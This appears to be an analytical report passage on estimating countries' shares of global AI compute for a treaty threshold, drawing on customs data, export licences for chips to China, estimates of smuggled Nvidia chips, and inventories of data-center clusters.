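Epoch AI's estimate combines customs records with data on domestic production. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that Epoch AI used the fact that manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. This makes the task much easier, because Taiwan records where almost every such chip designed outside China goes after packaging.

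Chinese-made chips that stay in China never cross a border as finished products, so Epoch AI has to estimate their number from production. Its figure for China therefore depends on the disputed count of Huawei's Ascend chips. If manufacturers start packaging large numbers of chips in the United States, those chips will also be missing from customs records, and the records will become less useful for measuring American compute.

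The American share of new compute has been rising. It was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relayed Epoch AI's yearly figures. Epoch AI's sales data imply that buyers took roughly 10 million H100e before 2025, slightly more in 2025, and about 10 million in the first half of 2026 if growth kept its pace. Because these amounts are similar, the three periods can be weighted equally. The average of 62%, 72% and 78% is 71%, which is consistent with the overall share of 72%.

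By the same arithmetic, the American share of the stock was about 67% at the end of 2025. On these estimates, the United States alone would have crossed a 70% threshold, counting compute by location, in the first half of 2026. But if the estimate of 72% overstates American compute by 10% relative to everyone else's, the true share is about 70%. An error of that size is quite possible in data that depend on tracing servers through several countries.

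An 80% threshold by location would need more members. If China stayed out, the United States would have to recruit states that together host about 8 of the remaining 18 percentage points. American companies owned at least 77% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, and possibly well over 80%. If the 77% and the 67% by location are both right, at least a tenth of it was American-owned but located abroad.

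China's share also depends on whether the estimator counts chips or compute. Banyan Hill reported that China received about 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of the compute, so the average chip in China had about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere. Counting chips instead of compute would nearly double China's apparent share.

The 10% based on import figures is also higher than the 5.5% of world compute that Chinese companies own according to Epoch AI's sales and ownership data. Part of the gap may arise because the import figures start in 2022, while the ownership figure is based on purchases in 2024 and 2025. Smuggling could account for most of the rest. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would bring the Chinese total to about 1.8 million, or 9% of the world total of 20 million.

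### Two records of the same trade

Every international shipment should appear in both the exporter's and the importer's statistics. Analysts call these paired records mirror trade data, and a large difference between them suggests that something went wrong. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Isabel Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares the two records of Malaysia's server trade with China. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

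Smuggling would produce this pattern. Malaysia has required permits since 2025 for the export and transit of powerful American-designed AI chips, so a smuggler there has a reason to mislabel a server or declare a false destination. The buyer in China has less reason to hide the import, because the shipment breaks American and Malaysian rules rather than a Chinese ban. The Malaysian seizures in 2026 show that smugglers mislabel servers for export, although officials did not name the final destination.

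The gap has other possible explanations too:

- **Freight.** Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values usually don't. If these added 10%, they would raise Malaysia's $0.6 billion to $0.66 billion, which closes almost none of the gap.
- **Route.** Exporters usually record the last destination they know of, while importers usually record the country where the goods were made. If a company built a server in Malaysia and sold it through Hong Kong, Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong and China would record an import from Malaysia. This could be entirely legal, and it could account for a large part of the gap.
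- **Transit.** Goods that pass through a free trade zone without formally entering the country may not appear in its trade statistics at all.
- **Classification.** One country may record a partly assembled server as a machine and the other may record it as parts.

An analyst can test whether trade routes explain the gap by checking if Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong and other trading hubs are large enough to fill it. If they are too small, smuggling becomes more likely. Juniewicz says only that the data are "consistent with" smuggling, which is appropriately cautious.

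Mirror data can also miss smuggled chips. If a company builds a server in Taiwan and smugglers take it through Malaysia, an honest Chinese declaration would give Taiwan as the country of origin, so the server would not add to the Malaysian discrepancy. A server that the Chinese buyer also declared as something else would not add to it either.

At $30,000 to $40,000 per H100, including a share of the server, $3.2 billion would buy about 80,000 to 107,000 H100s. That is only around 0.5% of world compute, and at most about a sixth of Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China. If Malaysia joined a treaty and China did not, wrongly counting those chips in Malaysia would raise the participants' share by about half a percentage point.

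Far more servers enter Malaysia than China reports receiving from it. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million in March 2024 and $3.4 million in March 2023. The March 2025 total is about half of what China recorded from Malaysia in two years. Some of the servers went into Malaysian data centers, and others may have continued to the United States, which bought 26.1 billion ringgit more of Malaysia's electrical and electronic goods in 2025 than in 2024. Taiwan's export figures don't distinguish these from the servers that went to China.

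A case from November 2026 shows how accurate trade statistics can still lead to a chip being counted in the wrong country. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that it had legally shipped a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 and that the same rack was later found in a Shanghai data center, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Taiwan's export record was correct when Gigabyte filed it. The company traced the rack by its serial numbers, which published trade statistics don't include.

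### Why an approval is not a delivery

Export licences seem to avoid the problem of vague product codes, because each licence lists the chip, the quantity and the buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on applications, and its rules also cover chips that Taiwanese factories make for American designers.

Licence data are usually confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish figures for China. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reported that companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reported that BIS approved 879,868 of them, or about 26%. The chips included Nvidia's H200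 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X.

The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, and the MI325X is about 1.3 times as fast, so the approvals came to roughly 1 million H100e. If all the approved chips had reached China, they would have nearly doubled the 1.1 million H100e that Chinese companies already owned. The effect on the treaty share depends heavily on which number an estimator uses. The table below assumes that China is the only country outside the agreement, that the chips add to a world stock of 20 million H100e, and that the requested chips had about the same mix as the approved ones.

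| Chips counted as delivered | China's share | Participants' share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| All approved chips | 10% | 90% |
| All requested chips | 21% | 79% |

Very few of the requested chips had shipped, though counting them all would push the participants below an 80% threshold. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* gives the timeline. The Trump administration cleared the H200 for China in December 2025, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. By May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s, but none had received any. In July a Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since said that it stopped shipping H200s to China, and the orders that Mathur lists were still marked "not shipped".

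Part of the delay was on the Chinese side. IFP, a Washington think tank, reported that Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, when it halted production to wait for Beijing to approve imports. Later that month Jensen Huang said that Nvidia would restart production. A sale therefore needed permission from two governments, and the American licence records covered only one. Nvidia's production is also a much tighter limit on exports than the licences, since 250,000 H200s are about a quarter of the compute that BIS approved.

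The approved numbers may not reflect what the buyers wanted. Nvidia had approval to send 75,000 H200s each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. AMD had approval to send similar numbers of chips to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, and 75,000 to the ride-hailing company DiDi. The same figure appears so often that it was probably a limit on each application. A company that applies through two suppliers may also intend to buy from only one.

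Licences are still useful as a ceiling on legal exports if the estimator pairs them with a record of deliveries. The administration's plan for H200 sales included a 25% fee for the US government, and the receipts would be a good check on deliveries. If the government had collected $1 billion, for example, sales would have been $4 billion, or about 130,000 to 180,000 chips at Epoch AI's price range of $22,000 to $30,000.

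### Destinations that needed no licence

Licence records leave out shipments that need no licence, including chips sold inside the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. Until November 2026, they also left out most shipments to several countries that analysts suspect of passing chips on to China.

BIS issued a rule on 16 November, effective three days later, that requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Before then, exporters could generally send chips to these countries without a licence, so there are no American licence records showing where those chips went during the years when much of today's stock was being built. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that press reports describe as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia,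 imported $4.6 billion of it from 2022 to 2025, according to C4ADS. At $40,000 per chip, that would be about 115,000 H100s. The Rakyat Post reports that financing documents link the rack found in Shanghai to a facility associated with a former Megaspeed executive.

These countries' governments may not know who holds the chips. After the discovery of the Gigabyte rack, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer records. To declare its compute under a treaty today, Malaysia would need the information its government was seeking from Nvidia.

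The rule also covers rented compute, which customs records assign to the country where the computers are. An exporter now needs a licence to supply any data center outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. Existing providers have 90 days to get one. Data centers that don't answer questions about their customers count as potential violators. ChinaTalk estimates that renting abroad supplies about a fifth of China's compute, and that the rented clusters amount to roughly 1.2 million H100s. If so, Chinese laboratories were renting about as much compute abroad as Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Licence applications under the new rule could provide the first official evidence of the amount rented.

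Exporters don't need a licence to ship to the five countries if the buyer is headquartered in the United States, but they must report those shipments every month. The reports could be as useful to an estimator as the licences, because they should describe chips that have actually been shipped. But they go to the Commerce Department, and treaty participants would see them only if the United States shared them. ChinaTalk also doubts that the department will enforce the rule.

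New export rules also change the trade that customs records measure. Tom's Hardware linked the jump in Taiwanese shipments to Malaysia in March 2025 to buyers who wanted hardware before an earlier American rule took effect. After the November 2026 rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. When a pause follows a year of rushed purchases, a country's imports first overstate and then understate its normal rate of buying. Treaty drafters who announce a threshold date in advance should expect the same rush, especially from buyers who plan to stay outside the agreement.

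## Estimates of smuggled chips

Customs records and licences describe declared trade, so they do not show where chips go when smugglers make false declarations. The world total already includes smuggled chips because Nvidia reported selling them, but an estimator unaware of the smuggling will count them in Malaysia or Singapore after they have gone to China.

The most detailed public estimate comes from Isabel Juniewicz's *Diversion and resale*, published by Epoch AI in April 2026. Juniewicz estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. She used two methods, one starting with chips diverted from legal supply chains outside China and the other with the people selling smuggled chips inside China. Since nearly every smuggled chip has to be both diverted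 and sold, the two results should roughly agree.

### Adding up the known cases

Juniewicz estimated the diversion route by listing the alleged diversions of 2024 and 2025 that she found in indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The cases of the American server maker Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and the Singapore importer Megaspeed (111,000 H100e) account for nearly 90% of that compute, and ten smaller cases make up the rest.

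In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two other men with diverting servers to China. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* distinguishes the roughly $2.5 billion of servers that a company in Southeast Asia bought in 2024 and 2025 from the roughly $510 million of shipments that prosecutors specifically describe as reaching China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI's 141,000 H100e corresponds to the full $2.5 billion. Counting only the $510 million would give about 29,000 H100e and cut the total for the whole list to about 170,000. But the indictment also alleges that the buyer had no room for so many servers and that brokers diverted most of them to China. Juniewicz therefore assumes that servers worth $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion reached China, which is a fair reading of an allegation that no court has yet ruled on.

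The calculation from the list to a total has three steps. This version uses the middle of each range:

1. Discount each case for chips that may not have reached China. Supermicro falls to 106,000 H100e. For Megaspeed, Epoch AI allows anything from none to all of the missing chips, so half is 56,000. With 30,000 for the smaller cases, the sum is about 190,000.
2. Multiply by 80%, Epoch AI's median for the accuracy of the reports. This leaves about 152,000.
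3. Divide by the detection rate, the share of all diverted compute that reporters or prosecutors have discovered. Epoch AI's median is 25%, so the total is about 610,000.

Epoch AI's simulation, which draws from the full ranges, gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

### The missing chips at Megaspeed

The Megaspeed figure comes from an inventory check. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and that Nvidia had catalogued servers at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The difference is about 50,000 chips, more than a third of the imports. An inspector can find such a gap by comparing delivery records with an on-site count, without knowing who the smugglers are or how they work, so a treaty could apply the same check to every large importer.

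A count cannot show where the missing chips went. They could be in a warehouse, in another Southeast Asian country or in China, which is why Epoch AI's range for this case starts at zero. A count also cannot prove that the chips an inspector saw will stay where they are. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) paper, repeats The Information's account of a broker who bought 2,400 H100s for a Chinese company. He rented space in a Malaysian data center to hold them in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect, and some weeks later the chips went to China. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed auditors substitute servers and moved identification labels, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. Some of the 86,000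 chips could also be serving Chinese customers over the internet without leaving the building.

Official checks have not settled the matter. The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In June 2025 its agents visited Megaspeed with Singapore police, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and Commerce published a joint account of the investigation without announcing charges.

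The alleged quantity has grown. According to press reports in November 2026, a network linked to Megaspeed moved about 240,000 chips to China, mostly H100s and H200s, worth $7.5 billion. If all of them arrived, they would equal more than a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. But EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) notes that the network supplied either chips or access to their computing power, and that the account did not establish how much hardware physically reached China. A count of all 240,000 as smuggled would probably include some rented chips.

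### How much smuggling goes undetected

The diversion estimate depends most on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. The table shows two starting figures divided by different assumed detection rates. The first is the 152,000 H100e left after the discounts above. The second is the full 282,000, which assumes that every allegation is true and every chip arrived.

| Detection rate | Total from 152,000 H100e | Total from 282,000 H100e |
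|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 610,000 | 1.1 million |
| 60% | 250,000 | 470,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 350,000 |

Raising the rate from 10% to 80% divides the estimated total by eight, while accepting every allegation instead of discounting them changes it by less than a factor of two.

Epoch AI gives two inconsistent versions of the rate. The main text has a median of 25% with a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, and a note has a median of 24.5% with an interval of 10% to 60%. The simulation probably uses the note's version. If the rate follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), its median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends, which is 24.5% for 10% and 60% but 28% for 10% and 80%. The discrepancy affects only the low end of the total, which is 250,000 at a 60% rate and 190,000 at 80%.

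The basis for the 25% is a bigger problem. Juniewicz was guided by estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. She considers these crimes more similar to chip smuggling than drug trafficking is, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The Supermicro case supports her view, since one investigation uncovered two years of purchases.

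Tax authorities can audit people at random to find out how much their ordinary checks miss, but no one has published a random audit of AI chip buyers. Tax inspectors also work in their own country, while BIS has to investigate smuggling abroad. According to Grunewald and Fist, BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law reportedly limits its investigations inside China. Some discoveries depend on luck. Tom's Hardware describes a Taiwanese case, found during a drug investigation, in which prosecutors accuse nine people of illegally exporting 130 servers, 74 of which reached China. All this suggests a detection rate below 25%.

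Open trade records show even less smuggling. C4ADS found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. At $30,000 a chip, the shipments would contain about 450 chips, bringing the total to about 500, or less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

A single detection rate for all cases is also doubtful, because a scheme that moves 80,000 chips is probably easier to discover than one that moves 80. After the discounts, the two large cases contribute 129,000 H100e and the small ones 24,000. If investigators find 80% of the compute in large schemes and 10% of it in small ones, the total is 129,000 / 0.8 + 24,000 / 0.1, or about 400,000 H100e, which is a third less than a flat 25% rate gives. If the largest smugglers are the best at hiding, the total could be well over a million.

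The detection rate should also rise over time. In October 2026 American authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer and accused him of illegally sending China more than $300 million of servers in 2023 and 2024. Those servers held roughly 10,000 chips, which Epoch AI's April list could not have included. The estimated total already allowed for undiscovered schemes like this one, so the discovery is mainly a reason to raise the detection rate. The total should go up only if the case is larger than the estimator expected to find. Adding the chips to the list while keeping the rate at 25% would raise the total by up to 40,000.

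Estimators could get a detection rate from chip smuggling itself by comparing the cases found by reporters with those found by prosecutors. Suppose reporters had uncovered 12 schemes and prosecutors 8, with 4 schemes on both lists. Reporters would then have found half of the prosecutors' cases, so their 12 would be about half of all schemes, and the total would be about 24. Biologists count fish in a lake in a similar way. The method assumes that the lists are independent, but reporters follow indictments and prosecutors read the news, so the overlap would be too large and the estimated total too low. The result would still be a useful check on a rate borrowed from tax evasion.

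### Counting sellers in China

Smuggled chips can be estimated from resale because selling them is legal in China, so dealers advertise them. Grunewald and Fist devised this method for their 2024 estimate, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal had reported more than 70 distributors and spoken to 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist allowed for fake and undiscovered sellers by using a range of 38 to 150, and assumed that each sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, 75 sellers and 130 chips a month each, give about 117,000 chips a year. The low ends give about 8,000 and the high ends 1.8 million.

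The volume per seller is the weaker input. Grunewald and Fist calculated an average of about 200 chips per seller per year from news reports, which is the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 sellers would move 15,000 chips. They set the range higher because reporters had described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because larger smugglers may have avoided the press. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a few large sellers about whom little is known.

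Online listings provide a partial check. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and single-card listings about 400, which implies that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024. They warn that some listings are probably fake and that the biggest deals never appear online. Two dealers could also advertise the same chips, and a chip resold between dealers counts towards both dealers' sales.

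Juniewicz kept the range of sellers for 2024 and widened it to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when reporters published less about how many sellers there were. She also allowed for much larger dealers between April and July 2025, after Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in those months, nearly $400 million of it through one dealer. Finally, she allowed for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. In her median case, dealers handle 82% of the chips, so 100,000 chips sold by dealers imply about 122,000 in total.

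The resale-based estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Direct evidence accounts for far fewer chips. The $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times reported amounts to about 44,000 H100e over roughly three months, compared with an average of 120,000 per quarter implied by Epoch AI's final median for 2025.

### Why averaging narrows the interval

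Epoch AI combines the two routes by averaging a random draw from each, with more weight on diversion because the evidence for it is firmer. This gives the published estimate of 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The upper end of the combined interval is 5.5 times the lower end, compared with about 9 times for diversion and 10 for resale.

As in the AMD example, the interval narrows because an average of two draws is very high only if the draws from both routes are high. Averaging also raises the median, because each distribution has a long tail of high values that pulls the averages up.

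This would be sound if the two routes were independent measurements. A rough reconstruction suggests that Epoch AI treats them as independent. Fitting lognormal curves to the two published intervals and averaging them independently, with 60% of the weight on diversion, gives a median of about 670,000 and an interval of roughly 300,000 to 1.5 million, very close to the published result.

But the two routes share evidence. Five of the smaller cases appear in both sets of data, and the dealers the Financial Times reported on were selling Supermicro servers, some of which may be the servers in the indictment. If the two routes' errors always went in the same direction, the combined interval would be about 200,000 to 1.9 million. It would be about the same if only one route were right and the estimator did not know which. The published interval is probably too narrow at both ends, and this wider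 one is easier to defend.

### Estimates that share their inputs

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total smuggled through 2025 at 452,000 H100e. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 alone is about 140,000 chips. Epoch AI converts this to 103,000 H100e because Grunewald and Fist assumed that about a third of the chips were older, slower A100s.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total in H100e | 90% interval for the total |
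|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

(Epoch AI's medians for the two years do not add up to its total because the distributions are skewed.)

Each median is well inside the others' intervals, but this is weak confirmation because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, counting each chip as one H100e, and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Juniewicz used Grunewald and Fist's range for the number of sellers in 2024 and their figures for sales per seller. All three estimates rely on the same few newspaper investigations, and ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both rely on the Supermicro case. If the Journal's 70 distributors were 35 dealers each using two names,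 all three estimates would be too high. Epoch AI's would be affected least, since its diversion route does not use the number of sellers.

New evidence has tended to push the estimates up. In 2023 Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that a concerted effort would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. By June 2025 their median estimate for 2024 was 140,000. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro charges became public.

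ChinaTalk also published a more independent check, in which a second analyst estimated China's total compute from what its companies would need to train and run their models. The result, about 2.8 million H100e, is nearly the same as ChinaTalk's count of chips from all sources. However, smuggled chips make up only 452,000 H100e of that count. Replacing that figure with the top of Epoch AI's interval would raise the count to about 4 million, still within ChinaTalk's own interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The check therefore could not distinguish a small smuggling trade from a very large one.

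### Estimates for 2026

Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025. For 2026, IFP assumed that smugglers would take 4% of the chips American companies planned to produce, or 276,000 chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). That would be 276,000 H100e if all the chips were H100s, or about 690,000 if they were all Blackwells. The assumed 4% is close to Epoch AI's median for 2025, which is a little under 5% of the compute sold that year.

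Evidence on whether smuggling has since grown is mixed. Juniewicz expected that looser American export rules and the break-up of several large smuggling operations might reduce it. Expansión cites a Financial Times report that black-market prices had doubled in the preceding months, which could mean that fewer chips were reaching buyers or that demand had risen.

The newest and highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, which said in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China in recent years, and that the US Commerce Department had come to a similar conclusion. SemiAnalysis has not disclosed the number of chips or the mix of models. Tom's Hardware calculated that 1.5 gigawatts would be about 2.1 million H200s at 700 watts each, or 1.5 million B200s, a Blackwell model, at 1,000 watts each. That is 2.1 million to 3.75 million H100e, several times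 Epoch AI's median.

The gap between the SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimates may be smaller than it looks. Tom's Hardware divided SemiAnalysis's power figure by the power rating of the chip alone, but a chip in a working data center needs roughly twice that, including the rest of the server and cooling. If SemiAnalysis meant the power of whole data centers, its figure implies about 1.1 million to 1.9 million H100e. Adding 690,000 for 2026 to Epoch AI's median gives about 1.35 million, within that range. If SemiAnalysis meant the chips alone, even the low end of its estimate is above the top of Epoch AI's interval for 2025, and smugglers would have had to move at least 500,000 H100e in 2026 to make up the difference.

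## Inventories of data centers and computing clusters

Nearly every AI chip, smuggled or not, ends up in a data center. Researchers can therefore list the world's computing clusters (groups of AI chips that work together at one site) and add up the compute in each country. This method gives shares by location and does not rely on customs declarations, but it covers only publicly described sites.

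The best-documented list is the one Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Epoch AI maintains it, now under the name GPU Clusters. According to Epoch AI, in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the listed computing performance and China had 15%.

### How researchers compile the list

Pilz and colleagues include a cluster if it contains AI chips, is on one campus, and, when it opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the largest known cluster. In March 2025 the minimum was about 2,000 H100 equivalents, so the list omits smaller clusters, however many a country has.

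To find clusters, they searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", both in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025 and country by country. The searches returned more than 20,000 websites, from which a language model extracted the names and chip counts of about 2,500 possible clusters. They then checked these by hand, looking for the type and number of chips, the owner, the location and the opening date. They added clusters from existing lists and company announcements, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for sites in China and Hong Kong.

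The full dataset had 825 entries, but only 470 went into the analysis of national shares:

| Reason for removing an entry | Entries |
|---|---|
| Too small, or outside the definition for another reason | 99 |
| Possible duplicate | 92 |
| Not clearly a single site | 36 |
| Certainty below "Likely" | 15 |
| Planned but not yet operating | 113 |

The certainty rating indicates how likely a cluster is to exist roughly as its entry describes. Owners often give vague figures, such as Amazon's "more than 4,000" chips, or only a site's power capacity. The researchers then estimate the compute, explain their reasoning in a note and lower the rating where necessary.

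Duplicates arise because a chip supplier, a cloud company and its tenant may each announce the same cluster under a different name. Pilz and colleagues flag an entry if they see more than a 25% chance that it repeats another, and keep the one with more information. Epoch AI's current definitions set this threshold at 20%. Removing flagged entries prevents double counting but also removes some distinct clusters. If the flagged entries had an average 50% chance of being duplicates, dropping all 92 would remove about 46 distinct clusters.

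When a cluster's performance grows by more than 20%, or its owner replaces most of its chips, the researchers create a new entry and link it to the old one. An analyst who ignores the links will count the original chips twice.

### How much the list misses

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their list covers 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Chip sales data support this estimate. The list has roughly 1.1 million H100e for March 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), using Epoch AI's sales data, gives a world total of 6.9 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 9.6 million three months later. The list therefore had 11% to 16% of all the chips sold, though some of those chips were not yet running.

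Coverage varies widely between chips and between owners:

| Chips | Share on the list |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | under 4% |
| Nvidia chips made for China | about 2% |
| Meta's H100s | 43% |
| Microsoft's H100s | 14–25% |
| ByteDance's chips of the H100's generation | 3% |

Nvidia and AMD publicise large installations to attract new customers. Google has mostly used its TPUs itself, so it gains little from publicising them. Companies may also announce only their largest cluster.

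Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) still puts that inventory's coverage at 10% to 20%, as of early 2025. Epoch AI's latest coverage figure is for a separate database of large data centers, which it builds from satellite images, permits and public documents. *AI data centers* estimates that this database covered 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, across only 86 sites. If the world total were 20 million H100e, those sites would average about 100,000 H100e each. Because so much compute is in a few very large sites, finding another one adds far more coverage than finding dozens of small ones.

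Even a list covering 44% of world compute leaves room for large errors. If a list covers a fraction c of world compute and participants hold a share s of the listed compute, their true share is between c × s, if non-participants own every missing chip, and c × s + (1 − c), if participants own them all. For example, if participants hold 85% of the listed compute, their true share is between 13% and 98% when the list covers 15% of world compute, and between 37% and 93% when it covers 44%. Proving an 80% share without assumptions about the missing sites would require listing participants' clusters that make up 80% of world compute.

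### Random gaps and one-sided gaps

Missing sites distort the estimated shares much less if they are missing at random. Suppose the world has 1,000 clusters of equal size, participants own 800 of them, and the list contains a random 150. The participants' share of the list will fall between about 75% and 85% nine times out of ten. With only 100 clusters in the world and 15 on the list, the range is roughly 65% to 95%.

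Clusters vary so much in size that a single one can shift a country's share. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips and about a sixth of all the computing performance on the list. Without it, the American share would have been 70% instead of 75%. Pilz and colleagues also found that China's share reached about 40% at the start of 2022, but could not tell whether that was real or a result of low coverage.

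One-sided gaps do not shrink as the list grows. If owners in one country disclose half as much of their compute as owners elsewhere, that country's listed compute has to be doubled before anyone compares it with the rest. This table starts from the listed shares, 15% for China and 85% for all other countries:

| Disclosure in China compared with elsewhere | China's true share | Share of all other countries |
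|---|---|---|
| One third | 35% | 65% |
| Half | 26% | 74% |
| The same | 15% | 85% |
| Twice | 8% | 92% |

If every country except China had joined, the treaty would meet an 80% threshold in the last two rows and miss it in the first two. The list cannot be used to determine which row is right because it has no information about the clusters missing from it.

Chinese owners of computing clusters have good reasons to disclose less. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of Chinese supercomputers often led to American sanctions, and in 2022 China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues report that Chinese websites cited in public reports have since been redacted or replaced with malware. They therefore withhold their method for finding Chinese clusters. Epoch AI conceals the clusters' names and rounds their numbers to one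 significant figure, so that 14,000 chips appear as 10,000. These precautions protect the sources, but a state whose obligations depended on the Chinese figure could not check it.

The timing of announcements can also distort a country's measured share. Pilz and colleagues usually date a cluster from the first report that it exists, which may come months after it opens. Stanford HAI estimates that world compute grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a country whose owners announce their clusters three months later than everyone else will appear to have about 26% less compute than it does. If that country were the only non-participant and held a true 20%, the participants' share would appear to be 84% instead of 80%.

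### Is the Chinese figure too low?

Pilz and colleagues tested their list's coverage of China by comparing its Chinese total with an estimate by the market research firm IDC. The list covered 10–20% of IDC's total in every year from 2020 to 2024, about the same as its coverage worldwide. This suggests that Chinese secrecy has not biased the national shares much.

The list's coverage of China rose from 10% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 because the Chinese compute on the list grew 3.5-fold while IDC's total for China grew 1.7-fold. A change like that could nearly double China's share of the list even if its share of world compute stayed the same. IDC's total is an estimate, and if it omits smuggled chips, the true coverage is lower. Pilz and colleagues found no reliable total for any other country, so they could not check coverage of the United States the same way.

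The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* uses Epoch AI's dataset more cautiously, warning that the Chinese figures include only verified systems and are lower bounds. In its data, listed American compute rose by 52% between December 2024 and July 2025, while listed Chinese compute rose by 3%, or about 10,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2025 is 480,000 H100 equivalents, so the small Chinese increase probably reflects what owners disclosed rather than what they installed.

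The Federal Reserve's figures for March 2025 imply shares of about 65% for the United States and just over 20% for China, while Pilz and colleagues, using the same dataset, give 75% and 15% for that month. The Federal Reserve's staff may have kept entries that Pilz and colleagues filtered out, or used a later version of the dataset with more Chinese clusters.

Counting in H100e instead of 16-bit performance moves the result in the other direction. The 75% and 15% are shares of 16-bit performance, and by that measure the United States has 4.8 times as much listed compute as China. Pilz and colleagues base H100e on 8-bit speed where a chip supports it. In that unit, the list has 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union, so the American total is 7.7 times the Chinese one and China's share is at most 11%. The ratio probably rises because many of the listed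 Chinese systems have no 8-bit mode or no recorded 8-bit speed. China's share in H100e is close to Epoch AI's later estimate of about 10%, which is based on import records.

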